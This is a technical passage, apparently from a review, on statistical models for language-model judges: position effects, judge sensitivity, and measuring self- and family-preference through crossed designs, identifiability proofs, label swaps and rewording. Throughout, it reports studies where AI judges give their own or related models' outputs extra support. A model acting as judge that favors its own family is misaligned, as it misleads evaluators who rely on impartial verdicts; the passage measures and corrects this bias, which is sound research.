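Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on 65,208 judgments that Xu and colleagues had released with their judge-aware ranking model. Liu and colleagues' model adds three terms per judge to the difference in quality, one each for position, response length and whether a response comes from the judge's model family. They compared it with simpler versions, including the model with only judge sensitivities.

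"Separating Source Bias from Position and Quality Effects in AI Judgments with Paired Comparison Models" first tested whether omitting the position effect lowers the estimate of a judge's sensitivity. It estimated position effects and candidate scores on 594 of the 990 questions in the In-House dataset, then estimated each judge's sensitivity on 198 other questions, once with the position effect and once without. The ratio of the two estimates should be close to 1 − D². Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios had a correlation of 0.99. Including position raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges, with Llama-4-Scout's rising from 0.36 to 0.67.

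The correlation depends heavily on two of the 15 judges, because the predicted loss of sensitivity is below 7% for nine of them. The two are Llama-4-Scout and gemma-3n-E4B, which have the strongest leans of these 15. For gemma-3n-E4B, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.38, and the observed ratio was 0.47. The analysis also leaves out the three judges with the strongest position effects of all 18, because at least one of their estimated sensitivities was zero. Still, the flattening is real and has roughly the predicted size for judges with moderate leans.

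Swap-and-average led to a similar loss of sensitivity. Most judges in this dataset lost little, but a few lost much more. For the typical judge among the 15, sensitivity after averaging was 93% of the value from the model with a position term. It was 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout.

In the second test, the researchers fitted each model to the verdicts on two thirds of the prompts and used it to predict the verdicts on the rest. They measured error by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

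| Dataset | Judgments | Candidates | Judges | Log loss without position | Log loss with position | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 35,839 | 45 | 18 | 0.6232 | 0.4818 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 9,726 | 17 | 20 | 0.6089 | 0.5045 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 9,706 | 6 | 20 | 0.5206 | 0.4366 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 9,937 | 20 | 10 | 0.6147 | 0.5286 | 14% |

Position improved predictions more than any other single term on all four datasets. Adding length and family to a model with position reduced the loss by a further 0.007 on Chatbot Arena and made no clear difference on the other three. Davidson's model for ties did slightly better than counting ties as half wins, by at most 0.008, in a comparison that treated all judges as equally sensitive.

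These reductions show that position strongly influences verdicts, but not that the resulting rankings are better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of the swapped comparisons. Its verdicts are therefore very easy to predict once the paired comparison model includes position, but they provide almost no information about quality.

Including position can change which judges an evaluator would drop for low sensitivity. It replaced one of the three least sensitive judges on In-House, one on UltraFeedback, two on MT-Bench and none on Chatbot Arena. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges and its scaled sensitivity went from 0.01 to 0.60, so it was responding to quality despite a strong position preference. On In-House, however, its sensitivity in the held-out test was zero even after the adjustment. A low sensitivity can therefore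 come from omitting the position effect or from a judge that can't tell good responses from bad ones, and only a fit with a position term can distinguish the two.

Adding the position term also moved GPT-4 from second place to first, past claude-v1, in the MT-Bench ranking based on the judges' verdicts. GPT-4 also came first in a ranking from 1,689 human votes on the same responses. The term can change the ranking because the model estimates scores and sensitivities together, so an error in one can carry over to the other, especially when the orders are unbalanced.

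This check covers only six candidates, and the two rankings differ by a single swap between neighbors. The rank correlation with the human order was already 0.94 without the position term and rose to 1.00 with it. When the scores were used to predict individual human votes, the position term reduced log loss from 0.569 to 0.560. This improvement is probably real, since its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.014, but it is much smaller than the improvement in predicting the judges' verdicts.

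## Estimating the effect of who wrote the text

An evaluator can change the order of two responses and the judge that compares them, but can't change who wrote them. If a Qwen judge picks Qwen's responses more often than other judges do in the same comparisons, the quality of those responses can't explain the difference.

### The full equation

With a source term added, the log-odds that judge k picks response i, shown first, over response j are

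γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + βₖ + λₖᵢ − λₖⱼ

As before, γₖ is the judge's sensitivity, θᵢ − θⱼ is the difference in quality and βₖ is the judge's position effect. The new term λₖᵢ is judge k's extra support for candidate i, beyond what quality explains. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for the source term, but its equation leaves out judge sensitivity.

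When the evaluator swaps the responses, the position effect moves to the other response but λₖᵢ stays with response i. Showing both orders therefore separates position from everything else, but not source from quality. No amount of data from a single judge can separate those two, because if that judge has a sensitivity of 1, raising θᵢ by 0.5 and lowering λₖᵢ by 0.5 leaves every predicted probability unchanged. With several judges, θᵢ is the same for all of them, so the λs have to account for any differences between judges that sensitivity and position don't explain.

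### Four forms of the source term

The λs can follow a simple pattern or vary freely. This table gives the number of parameters for K judges and N candidates. The last column gives the counts for a study in which eight models, two from each of four families, all judge one another.

| Source term | Assumption | Parameters | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared own-family coefficient | All judges favor their own families equally | 1 | 1 |
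| One own-family coefficient per judge | A judge treats its own text and its siblings' text alike | K | 8 |
| Separate own and sibling coefficients | Judges in a family favor their siblings equally | K + number of families | 12 |
| Free judge-by-candidate interaction | None about families | (K − 1)(N − 2) | 42 |

With one shared coefficient φ, the source term is φ if only the first response comes from the judge's family, −φ if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, uses a shared coefficient in a regression that predicts whether a judge will call a response unacceptable. The regression also has a coefficient for each judge's strictness and one for each model that wrote responses. Judges were modestly more lenient toward responses from their own families.

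Katoch and colleagues estimate a shared coefficient of 0.411 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat prompts. At that value, a judge would pick its own family's response over an equally good one 60% of the time. They give no confidence interval and describe the pairwise verdicts as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 was the only judge, its bias toward OpenAI's models can't be separated from the quality of those models, and the estimate depends on the penalty used in fitting.

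Liu and colleagues use a family term with a separate coefficient for each judge. On held-out prompts, adding this term to a model with only quality and sensitivity barely improved predictions. Log loss fell by 0.0024 on Chatbot Arena, by less on two other datasets, and not at all on In-House. But held-out prediction is a weak test for source effects, because the family term only affects comparisons between a relative of the judge and a non-relative, and averaging over all comparisons dilutes its effect.

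With separate coefficients for own and sibling text, a judge can be estimated to have self-preference without family preference, or the reverse. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used this form for ratings and measured quality with human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated their own and one another's answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The sibling coefficients were positive for the Claude and GPT families but not for Llama or Mistral.

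Newer results are mixed on whether judges treat their own text and text from related models alike. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared each judge's support for related models with that of six unrelated judges. GPT-4o-mini gave its own responses 10.0 points more support than the unrelated judges did, but gave GPT-4's responses 7.0 points less. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own responses (−3.2) and favored those of the older Llama 3 70B (+5.3). A single family coefficient would average these opposite effects. However, the older models' responses were all in English and the newer models' were in six other languages, so language may explain part of the difference.

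Self-preference and preference for a sibling model from the same family were closer in size in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models from four families answered 620 medical questions from practicing physicians, and each model ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The two judges from a family ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that the family figure can't isolate sibling preference, because one of the two judges always wrote the answer. But if both averages weight all models equally, combining them gives separate estimates. Compared with judges from other families, models ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher and their siblings' answers about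 1.2 places higher.

### The free interaction

A free interaction makes no assumption about which judges favor which candidates. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give every judge its own score for every candidate. They then split these scores into a consensus (the average over judges), each judge's sensitivity to that consensus, and a remainder that captures systematic disagreement. To reduce the number of parameters, they build the remainder from a few patterns. Each pattern has one number per judge and one per candidate, and their product gives the judge's extra support for that candidate. With a single pattern, the remainder in the eight-model study needs 12 parameters instead of 42.

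This form can reveal affinities that nobody thought to look for, but it can understate self-preference. The split requires the remainder to be uncorrelated with the consensus, so part of a judge's preference for its own model is absorbed into its estimated sensitivity. Suppose three candidates have consensus scores of 1, 0 and −1, and one judge in a large panel has a sensitivity of 1 but adds 0.5 to its own model's score. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 1.25 if its model is the best of the three and 0.75 if it is the worst. In both cases, the remainder for its own model is only 0.08. The distortion shrinks as the number of candidates grows, but including an explicit coefficient for the judge's own text avoids it.

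An analyst who wants to measure self-preference should therefore start with separate own and sibling coefficients, and merge them only if their estimates are similar. The free interaction is more useful as a check for large affinities that these coefficients miss.

### Why favoring one's own family may reflect quality

Many studies look for bias without fitting a statistical model, by comparing a judge's support for responses from its own model family with its support for responses from other families. In this comparison, an unbiased judge would look biased if its family wrote the best responses, and a judge's bias could go unnoticed if its family wrote poor ones.

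Awuni and colleagues show this by splitting average support into parts. Let P(j,c) be the average support that a judge from family j gives to candidates from family c, where a win counts as 1 and a tie or a reversed pair as one half. Then

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is how generous judge family j is in general, and b_c is the extra support that candidate family c gets from judges on average, used as the measure of its quality. The interaction γ_jc is the extra support, beyond these terms, that judge family j gives candidate family c in particular. (With two subscripts, γ is an interaction, not a sensitivity.) By convention, the b terms add up to zero, and so do the interactions for each judge family and for each candidate family.

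In a pairwise study, every comparison splits one point between two candidates. If every judge compares all pairs equally often, each judge's average support is always one half, so μ is one half and every a_j is zero.

Now take family f in a study with four families. Its judge supports its own candidates at ½ + b_f + γ_ff. Since the judge's average over all four families is one half, its support for the other three must average ½ − (b_f + γ_ff)/3. The difference is

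(4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

This is the row-wise contrast, named after a table with one row per judge family and one column per candidate family. Quality, b_f, has the same weight in this contrast as bias.

The column-wise contrast holds the candidate fixed and compares judges. The other three judges support family f at an average of ½ + b_f − γ_ff/3, because the interactions for each candidate family add up to zero. Subtracting this from the own-family judge's support cancels b_f and leaves

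(4/3)γ_ff

The two contrasts gave different results in the medical study. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. Across the eight models, this win rate correlates at 0.94 with how highly the whole panel ranked the model's answers. The column-wise contrast correlates with the panel's ranking at only 0.39. By that contrast, all eight judges favored their own answers, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so by 0.32 places.

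A second experiment by Ansari and colleagues varied quality while keeping the judge the same. The models held consultations with a simulated patient, and the judges ranked them after two, four, six and eight turns. The panel ranked Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations first after two turns and last after eight. The win rate the model gave its own consultations fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, which would suggest that a strong bias towards them had turned into a bias against them. However, the column-wise contrast fell only from 0.62 to 0.41 places.

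An analyst working with ratings should subtract each judge's average as well as each candidate's. A judge's ratings have no fixed average, so a_j does not vanish when only the candidate is held fixed, and a strict judge looks biased against itself. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

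### Four model families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues applied the column-wise contrast to the same verdicts that gave the reversal rates in the previous section. The four model families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. In a crossed design, every judge compared all six pairs of candidate families in both orders on 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge rated its own text, so the results concern family preference and not self-preference. A fifth family, Falcon, failed a check set in advance because its judge declared ties in 88.5% of comparisons.

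This table lists the families from strongest to weakest by their Bradley–Terry scores. The contrasts are in percentage points.

| Family | Support from own-family judge | Support from other judges | Column-wise contrast (95% interval) | Row-wise contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) | 5.7 |
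| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) | −0.4 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi almost neutral under the row-wise contrast. Under the column-wise contrast, they are equally biased and all four families receive extra support from their own judge. The row-wise contrast correlates at 0.95 with the Bradley–Terry scores, and the column-wise contrast at −0.24. Four families are too few for the second correlation to mean much, but the algebra shows why the first is so high.

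The average over the four families is 6.7 points (5.3 to 8.4) with either contrast, because the b terms cancel. The error therefore doesn't affect a study that reports only the overall average, but it does affect one that compares families or names the most biased judge.

The 6.7-point gap also overstates how much a typical judge favors its own family, because the other judges favor their own families too, which lowers their support for everyone else's. If every judge gave its own family 5 extra points in each comparison with another family, own-family support would be 55% and support from other judges 48.3%, a gap of 6.7 points. The observed averages were 55.1% and 48.3%. However, Awuni and colleagues averaged verdicts over both orders, which shrinks source effects in judges with strong position effects.

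The effect was positive in every variation tested, but its size varied. It was 6.2 points on prompts set aside in advance and 6.6 with smaller judges at higher numerical precision. With those smaller judges, Qwen's contrast fell to 3.7 points, and its interval just included zero. Removing Qwen as a judge lowered the overall effect to 3.7 points. Across 72 combinations of prompt source, judge size and treatment of ties, the overall effect ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

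### Regression controls and human consensus

Awuni and colleagues also tested whether measured differences between the responses could explain the result. They fitted a logistic regression with an indicator for whether the judge and the candidate belong to the same family, then added controls in stages: Bradley–Terry quality, similarity in style, response length, and finally separate terms for each judge, candidate, opponent and type of task. The same-family coefficient was 0.270 without the controls and 0.301 with all of them.

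Human judgments then served as a control. Two annotators, working without knowing who wrote the texts, agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of these also had verdicts from all four judges. For these 248 pairs, the same-family coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdict in the model and 0.382 with it.

These checks are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the controls could not have lowered the coefficient. In a crossed design, exactly one of the four judges belongs to a response's family, whatever the response's quality or length. Any control that describes only the responses, such as the human verdict, is the same for all four judges and is therefore uncorrelated with the same-family indicator. The small increases in the coefficient are normal, because adding other useful predictors to a logistic regression tends to make its coefficients grow. The crossed design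 rules out quality as an explanation, and would do so without any human labels.

Only a control that differs between judges for the same response could explain the effect, and the study included two. Similarity in style between judge and candidate did not predict support (p = 0.91). The probability that the judge assigns to the text did predict support, and including it reduced the same-family coefficient considerably.

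### Sensitivity and ceilings distort simple contrasts

The column-wise contrast removes quality, but differences in judge sensitivity can still look like family preference. An insensitive judge supports every family at close to 50%, while a sensitive judge's support varies widely between families. Even without bias, a sensitive judge from a strong family will therefore support its own family more than other judges do. An insensitive judge from a weak family will too, because other judges support that family at a rate below 50%.

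Both cases occur in Awuni and colleagues' data. Qwen wrote the strongest responses, and its judge reversed the fewest verdicts when the order changed. Gemma's responses were below average, and its judge reversed by far the most. If each judge's support spreads out in proportion to the share of its verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, sensitivity alone would produce contrasts of about 2.5 points for Qwen, 1.4 for Gemma, and almost nothing for Llama and Yi. This rough calculation suggests that sensitivity explains about 1 of the 6.7 points. Fitting the full equation would remove this part, because the equation gives each judge its own γₖ.

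Percentages and ranks also have ceilings. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest self-preference, at 2.94 places, and Claude Opus 5 came fourth at 0.97. But the other judges already ranked Opus's answers at 2.0 on average, so Opus could have raised them by at most one place, and it ranked them at 1.04. Opus's log-odds of ranking its own answer above a competitor's were roughly 3.3 higher than the other judges', compared with a difference of 2.2 for Sol. The estimate for Opus is imprecise because its win rate is so close to 100%, but the ranks don't show that Opus is less biased than Sol.

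### Ordinary disagreement as a yardstick

Judges disagree about particular candidates even when neither judge is from the candidate's family. A same-family contrast suggests family preference only if it is clearly larger than these disagreements between unrelated judges.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* measures how much judges differ in their support for the same model. Four judges compared summaries by four models, and only GPT-OSS-120b was both a judge and a candidate. Its support for its own summaries was within 1.5 percentage points of the other judges' average, with no sign of self-preference. The researchers computed the same difference for all 16 judge-candidate pairs. The typical difference was 5.5 to 6.0 points in either direction, and the largest was 15.5. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported a Qwen model 13 to 16 points more than the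 other judges did, although the two models are unrelated.

The 6.7 points in Awuni and colleagues' study are about as large as this typical disagreement, so no single family's contrast would be remarkable, even though each interval excludes zero. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for ordinary differences between judges. The stronger evidence is that all four contrasts are positive, which would happen one time in 16 if their signs were random. Shuffling the family labels gave a similar result, with the true labels producing a larger effect than 96.2% of shuffles. This test can't give a much stronger result because there are only 24 ways to match four judge families with four candidate families. Ansari and colleagues also found eight positive effects from four families, and the average effect is large compared with the differences among answers of middling quality.

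Family preference is therefore probably common among language-model judges, but its size in any one family remains uncertain. Testing more families would reduce this uncertainty much more than adding prompts would.

### What a positive estimate means

A positive source effect shows that judges differ by source, but not which judge is right. If the Gemma judge favors Gemma's responses more than the other judges do, it may be overrating a familiar style, or its ratings may reflect merits that the others miss.

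Yu and colleagues invent an example of the second possibility. Three judges compare answers to a coding problem. One answer is correct but terse, and another is polished but has a fatal bug. The coding expert among the judges prefers the correct answer, while the two generalists prefer the polished one. Across the three judges, the correct answer wins only 31% of the time. The interaction shows that the expert disagrees with the panel, but if the expert had also written the correct answer, this disagreement would look exactly like self-preference.

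If every judge on the panel overrates Qwen's style, the extra support goes into b_c and counts as quality. The column-wise contrast only measures how much more the Qwen judge favors Qwen than the other judges do, so it misses any bias they all share, even if more judges with the same bias are added.

Mikhailov and colleagues subtract the support in the human labels from a judge's support for a related model, then subtract the same difference for the unrelated judges. When all judges compare the same responses, the human labels cancel, which leaves the column-wise contrast again. GPT-4o-mini's 10.0 points therefore measure its difference from the unrelated judges, and it could still be closer to the human labels than they are.

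## Designing comparisons that can separate the effects

Software will fit a source term to almost any set of comparisons, even one that contains no information about source. If the design doesn't identify the source effect, the estimate is meaningless, and collecting more data of the same kind won't fix it.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 1 compares four candidates. A and B come from its own family, and C and D come from other families. The judge compares every pair in both orders, so its position effect is known. The second column below gives the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit, which measure how strongly the judge supports each candidate, for whatever reason. The remaining columns split each score into quality and family preference, assuming three different sizes of preference.

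| Candidate | Fitted score | Quality if family preference is 0 | Quality if it is 0.70 | Quality if it is 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (own family) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| B (own family) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| C | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.65 | −0.36 |

All three splits predict the same probability for every comparison. For example, B beats C 69% of the time under each, even though C is the better candidate in the last column. Further comparisons by this judge could therefore never show which column is right.

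### Why more comparisons don't help

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that the problem is general. Its model gives every item i a free quality score θᵢ and a covariate xᵢ, which is a fixed property that may sway the judge, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The log-odds that the judge picks item i, shown first, over item j are

θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + β

where c is the effect of the property and β is the position effect. Now take any number δ, replace every θᵢ with θᵢ + δxᵢ, and replace c with c − δ. The log-odds become

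(θᵢ + δxᵢ) − (θⱼ + δxⱼ) + (c − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + β

The quality scores contribute an extra δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) and the covariate term loses the same amount, so the log-odds don't change. Because this holds for every comparison, no choice of pairs or number of repetitions can distinguish the two sets of values. The comparisons identify only the position effect and the sum θᵢ + cxᵢ, called apparent quality.

The regression table also shows this. The covariate's column is redundant because it equals the sum of the item columns, each multiplied by its item's xᵢ. For a pool of 30 items, the table had 32 columns but a rank of 30. The rank falls short by one because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, and by another because changes in the quality scores can offset a change in the bias. The position effect can still be estimated separately because the same two items appear in both orders.

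### How a penalty picks the answer

Analysts often add a penalty on large coefficients, or equivalently a prior centered on zero. The fit then has a unique solution even if the data leave c undetermined. Let w be the penalty weight on the squared quality scores and v the weight on c². Once there are enough verdicts to pin down the apparent qualities qᵢ, the estimate is

ĉ = w Σ(qᵢ − q̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / [w Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + v]

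where q̄ and x̄ are averages over the items. In the four-candidate example the first sum is 1.4 and the second is 1. With w set to 1, the estimated family preference is 1.27 if v is 0.1, 0.70 if v is 1, and 0.13 if v is 10. The evaluator has chosen the answer by choosing v.

The formula treats as bias any part of apparent quality that correlates with the covariate, which is right only if true quality is unrelated to the covariate. The researchers built pools of answers in which elaboration was independent of quality. In these pools, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts recovered 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, human raters also scored longer summaries higher, and correcting for length lowered recovery from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and the covariate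 passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending mainly on the size of the bias and the number of items.

For a source term, the corresponding assumption is that the judge's model family is no better than the others. This is a poor default because evaluators tend to pick strong models as judges, and other models in the same family are often strong too.

### The same content in two versions

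The proof requires each item to have its own quality score and a single value of the covariate. The researchers avoided this condition by presenting each list of six statements, some true and some false, in two versions. The terse version gave only the statements, and the elaborate version added an authoritative-sounding clause to each that contained no information. Both versions share one quality score, which cancels when the judge compares them. The log-odds that the judge chooses the elaborate version are c + β when it comes first and c − β when it comes second, so their average is c.

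To measure how precisely the verdicts determine c, the researchers computed a profile likelihood. They fixed c at each of nine values, from one below its estimate to one above, refitted the other parameters each time, and recorded the best log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, a difference of one nat means that the verdicts are 2.7 times as probable under one value of c as under the other. A 95% confidence interval usually includes the values of c whose log-likelihoods are within about 1.9 nats of the highest.

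They did this for four open-weight judges, four pool sizes and three random draws of content, which makes 48 pools. The last two columns show the range of the profile in nats.

| Contents | Comparisons per pool | Separate score for each version | Shared score for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

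With separate scores, the profile was flat in all 48 pools and stayed flat with 26 times as many comparisons. With shared scores, it ranged over 172.7 nats, so the best value of c makes the verdicts about 10⁷⁵ times as probable as the worst. This test requires refitting the quality scores for each value of c. If an analyst shifts c without refitting them, the likelihood drops even with separate scores, so the drop isn't evidence that the data can identify c.

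Both columns come from the same verdicts, so the only additional information is the assumption that the two versions are equally good. This assumption is much safer than a penalty because the researchers wrote the extra clauses to be empty, but if an elaboration made an answer more useful, c would include the improvement. A penalty can still distort the estimate. With 40 contents, a weak penalty on the quality scores moved c by 0.09 on average from its unpenalized value, while one 25 times as strong moved it by 0.66.

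### One judge or two families

With one judge, "same family as the judge" is a fixed property of each candidate, like xᵢ in the proof. It varies for a given candidate only if judges from different families compare the same texts.

Two families are still not enough. Suppose a GPT judge and a Claude judge, both with a sensitivity of 1, compare a GPT model with a Claude model. After removing position effects, the log-odds for the GPT model are 1.0 with the GPT judge and −0.2 with the Claude judge. Each number is the true quality difference, plus the GPT judge's family preference in the first case and minus the Claude judge's in the second. There are two equations for three unknowns, and all of these solutions fit:

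| GPT model's quality advantage | GPT judge's family preference | Claude judge's family preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The two preferences always add up to 1.2, so the verdicts identify their average, but not each judge's own preference or the quality difference. Assuming that the judges share one coefficient selects the middle row, but the verdicts can't show whether that assumption is true. The column-wise contrast also selects the middle row, because with two families it always gives both the same value.

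Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of candidates and judges from two families. If the quality scores of the first family rise by ζ relative to the second, a first-family judge with sensitivity γ favors its own family by γζ more. Lowering that judge's family coefficient by γζ cancels the change. For each second-family judge, raising the family coefficient by that judge's own γζ cancels it. In their example, both judges choose each model half the time. The models may be equal and the judges unbiased, or an unbiased judge might choose the first model 73% of the time, while the judge from that model's family underrates it and the other judge overrates its own family's model.

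### What an outside judge contributes

A judge from a third family is unrelated to the candidates, so its family term is zero and its verdicts measure the quality difference directly. If a Gemini judge with a sensitivity of 1 favors the GPT model with log-odds of 0.4, the middle row of the table is correct.

This conclusion assumes the Gemini judge has no lean of its own between GPT and Claude. If it leans toward GPT by 0.3, the true quality difference is 0.1, the first row is correct, and the GPT judge is three times as biased as the Claude judge rather than equally biased. A lean of this size would not be unusual. In the summary-judging study, GPT-4o-mini's extra support for an unrelated Qwen model corresponds to roughly 0.6 in log-odds for an evenly matched pair. Training on a model family's outputs might also make an outside judge lean toward that family.

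Collecting more verdicts from the same outside judge reduces sampling error but not the error from that judge's own lean. With 400 verdicts per judge on evenly matched pairs, sampling alone gives the GPT judge's family preference a standard error of about 0.14, and with 10,000 it falls to about 0.03. If outside judges typically lean by 0.3 in one direction or the other, relying on a single one adds an error of that size in both cases. Using four outside judges with unrelated leans would halve that added error.

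### Biases that every judge shares

Adding outside judges doesn't help with a bias that every judge shares, because that bias is still counted as quality, as it is in the column-wise contrast. A model can appear to separate the two by assuming that the shared bias adds the same number of log-odds for every judge, while the effect of quality varies with each judge's sensitivity. This depends entirely on the assumption, because a bias that grew with sensitivity would again be counted as quality. An evaluator who suspects a shared bias needs either evidence from outside the panel, such as human votes or checkable answers, or an experiment that changes the suspected cause while keeping the text the same.

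### The MT-Bench estimate

Katoch and colleagues' own-family coefficient of 0.411 probably does not meet these conditions. They say that GPT-4 produced both kinds of data in their study, pairwise verdicts and scores for single answers, and they attribute the coefficient to the GPT-4 judge. But they also report that position effects had a standard deviation of 0.337 across judges, which requires more than one judge, and they name only GPT-4.

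If GPT-4 was the only judge, the ridge penalty used in fitting determines the family-preference coefficient. GPT-4 came first in the human votes on MT-Bench responses that Liu and colleagues analyzed, so the penalty would cause part of a real lead to be counted as family preference. Treating several prompts or settings of GPT-4 as separate judges would not help, because they all belong to one family. If the other judges were human voters, the data would identify the coefficient, which would measure how much more GPT-4 favors OpenAI's models than people do, but that assumption conflicts with the description of the data.

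The scores for single answers could in principle supply the missing information. The printed equation for these scores includes the model's ability, the prompt's difficulty and the judge's severity, but no family term. If Katoch and colleagues fitted that equation, the scores determine the abilities, and 0.411 measures how much more GPT-4 favors OpenAI's models when comparing answers than when scoring them, because any favoritism in the scores would count as ability. However, their description of the combined model lists affinity among the judge parameters for the scores. If the same affinity term applies to both scores and comparisons, the data again cannot identify its coefficient, and the penalty determines the value.

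The reported corrections are also puzzling because they moved models affiliated with a judge's provider up and the others down, whereas removing a positive family preference should lower the affiliated models. The adjustments for position and length might outweigh that effect, but the 0.411 coefficient should not count as a measurement of self-preference without an interval and a list of judges.

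The position estimate is more reliable. It is −0.165, which indicates a preference for the second response, and its printed 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076. The midpoint of that interval is −0.089, but it would match the estimate if the upper limit were −0.076, so the plus sign is probably a misprint and the interval excludes zero. The size of the effect is less certain because the orders were unbalanced. Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and the reverse was true of the much weaker llama-13b. A penalty that pulls their scores together would shift some of Claude's wins into the position term, which would also make it negative.

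### Swapping labels on identical text

If the same text carries the judge's name in one trial and a rival's in another, its quality cancels out when the trials are compared. Quality also cancels out when comparing two versions of the same content. One judge is then enough to identify a label effect.

Chae and colleagues crossed labels with true authors, so their experiment can estimate the effect of each. The judges scored lists of story elements that models had selected from a shared pool. On a seven-point scale, the self-label raised scores by 0.43 compared with the other label, while true authorship made a difference of only 0.02. However, the researchers had paired selections that the judge scored similarly without labels. This pairing removed any self-preference already in those scores, so the small authorship difference is not evidence against self-preference.

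The stage without labels is better evidence. There, judges scored their own selections 0.18 higher after controls for quality and severity. Excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores reduced this difference to 0.003. The effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of at least 0.41, so an average near zero doesn't show that each judge was neutral.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) separated the effect of the text from that of its label without such pairing. Models from three families wrote 90 texts, and a judge from each family scored every text from 0 to 10 under eight filenames, which were neutral or named a model or a person.

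| Judge | Own family's text, neutral filename | Own label instead of a rival's, on own family's text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

Stated authorship hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol, so a belief about who wrote the text is unlikely to explain most of its +0.34. But the model might have recognized the text and ignored the filename.

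For the first column, Popov predicted each judge's score for its own family from the six combinations in which judge and writer came from different families. This assumes that no judge favors one of the other two families over the other, and that all three judges are equally sensitive. The second assumption is doubtful, because on four texts that Popov wrote, Sonnet's scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 and Sol's only from 4.6 to 6.5. Differences in sensitivity may account for part of these estimates, including Sonnet's negative one.

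Label effects also depend on the text. On Popov's own four texts, the effect of Sonnet's own label compared with a rival's ranged from −0.56 to +0.75, so a label experiment needs many texts. It should also present labels the way the real evaluation does. In a small check, the Claude label raised Sonnet's score for one text when the text was in the prompt and lowered it when the text was an uploaded file.

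A name like "Claude" also carries a reputation, which the label "your own selection" avoids. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) controlled for reputation by changing which model the judge was told it was. They asked GPT-4o to pair the names GPT and Gemini with pleasant and unpleasant words. It favored GPT in 94% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told it was Gemini. The names and their reputations were the same in both conditions, so the assigned identity caused the change. The study measured a preference for names, which may not extend to unlabelled text.

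Label swaps can reveal biases that crossed judges miss. All three of Popov's judges scored model-written texts lower under a model's name than under a person's, by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 points. If every text had carried its true source's name, this shared penalty would have looked like a difference in quality. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reversed the author labels in a comparison of literary style and found that 13 AI models, as a group, shifted their judgments in the same direction as human readers, but further. Comparing AI judgments with human votes would not expose a bias that both share.

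### Rewording text to hide its author

Most evaluations show no labels. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) changed the text instead, using another model to replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. The judge then compared its own answer with a competing model's, and the researchers looked at cases where only the competing model's answer was right.

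Judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often. The share of correct choices rose from 27% to 34% for Mistral-Small-24B, and by just over 3 percentage points for Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air.

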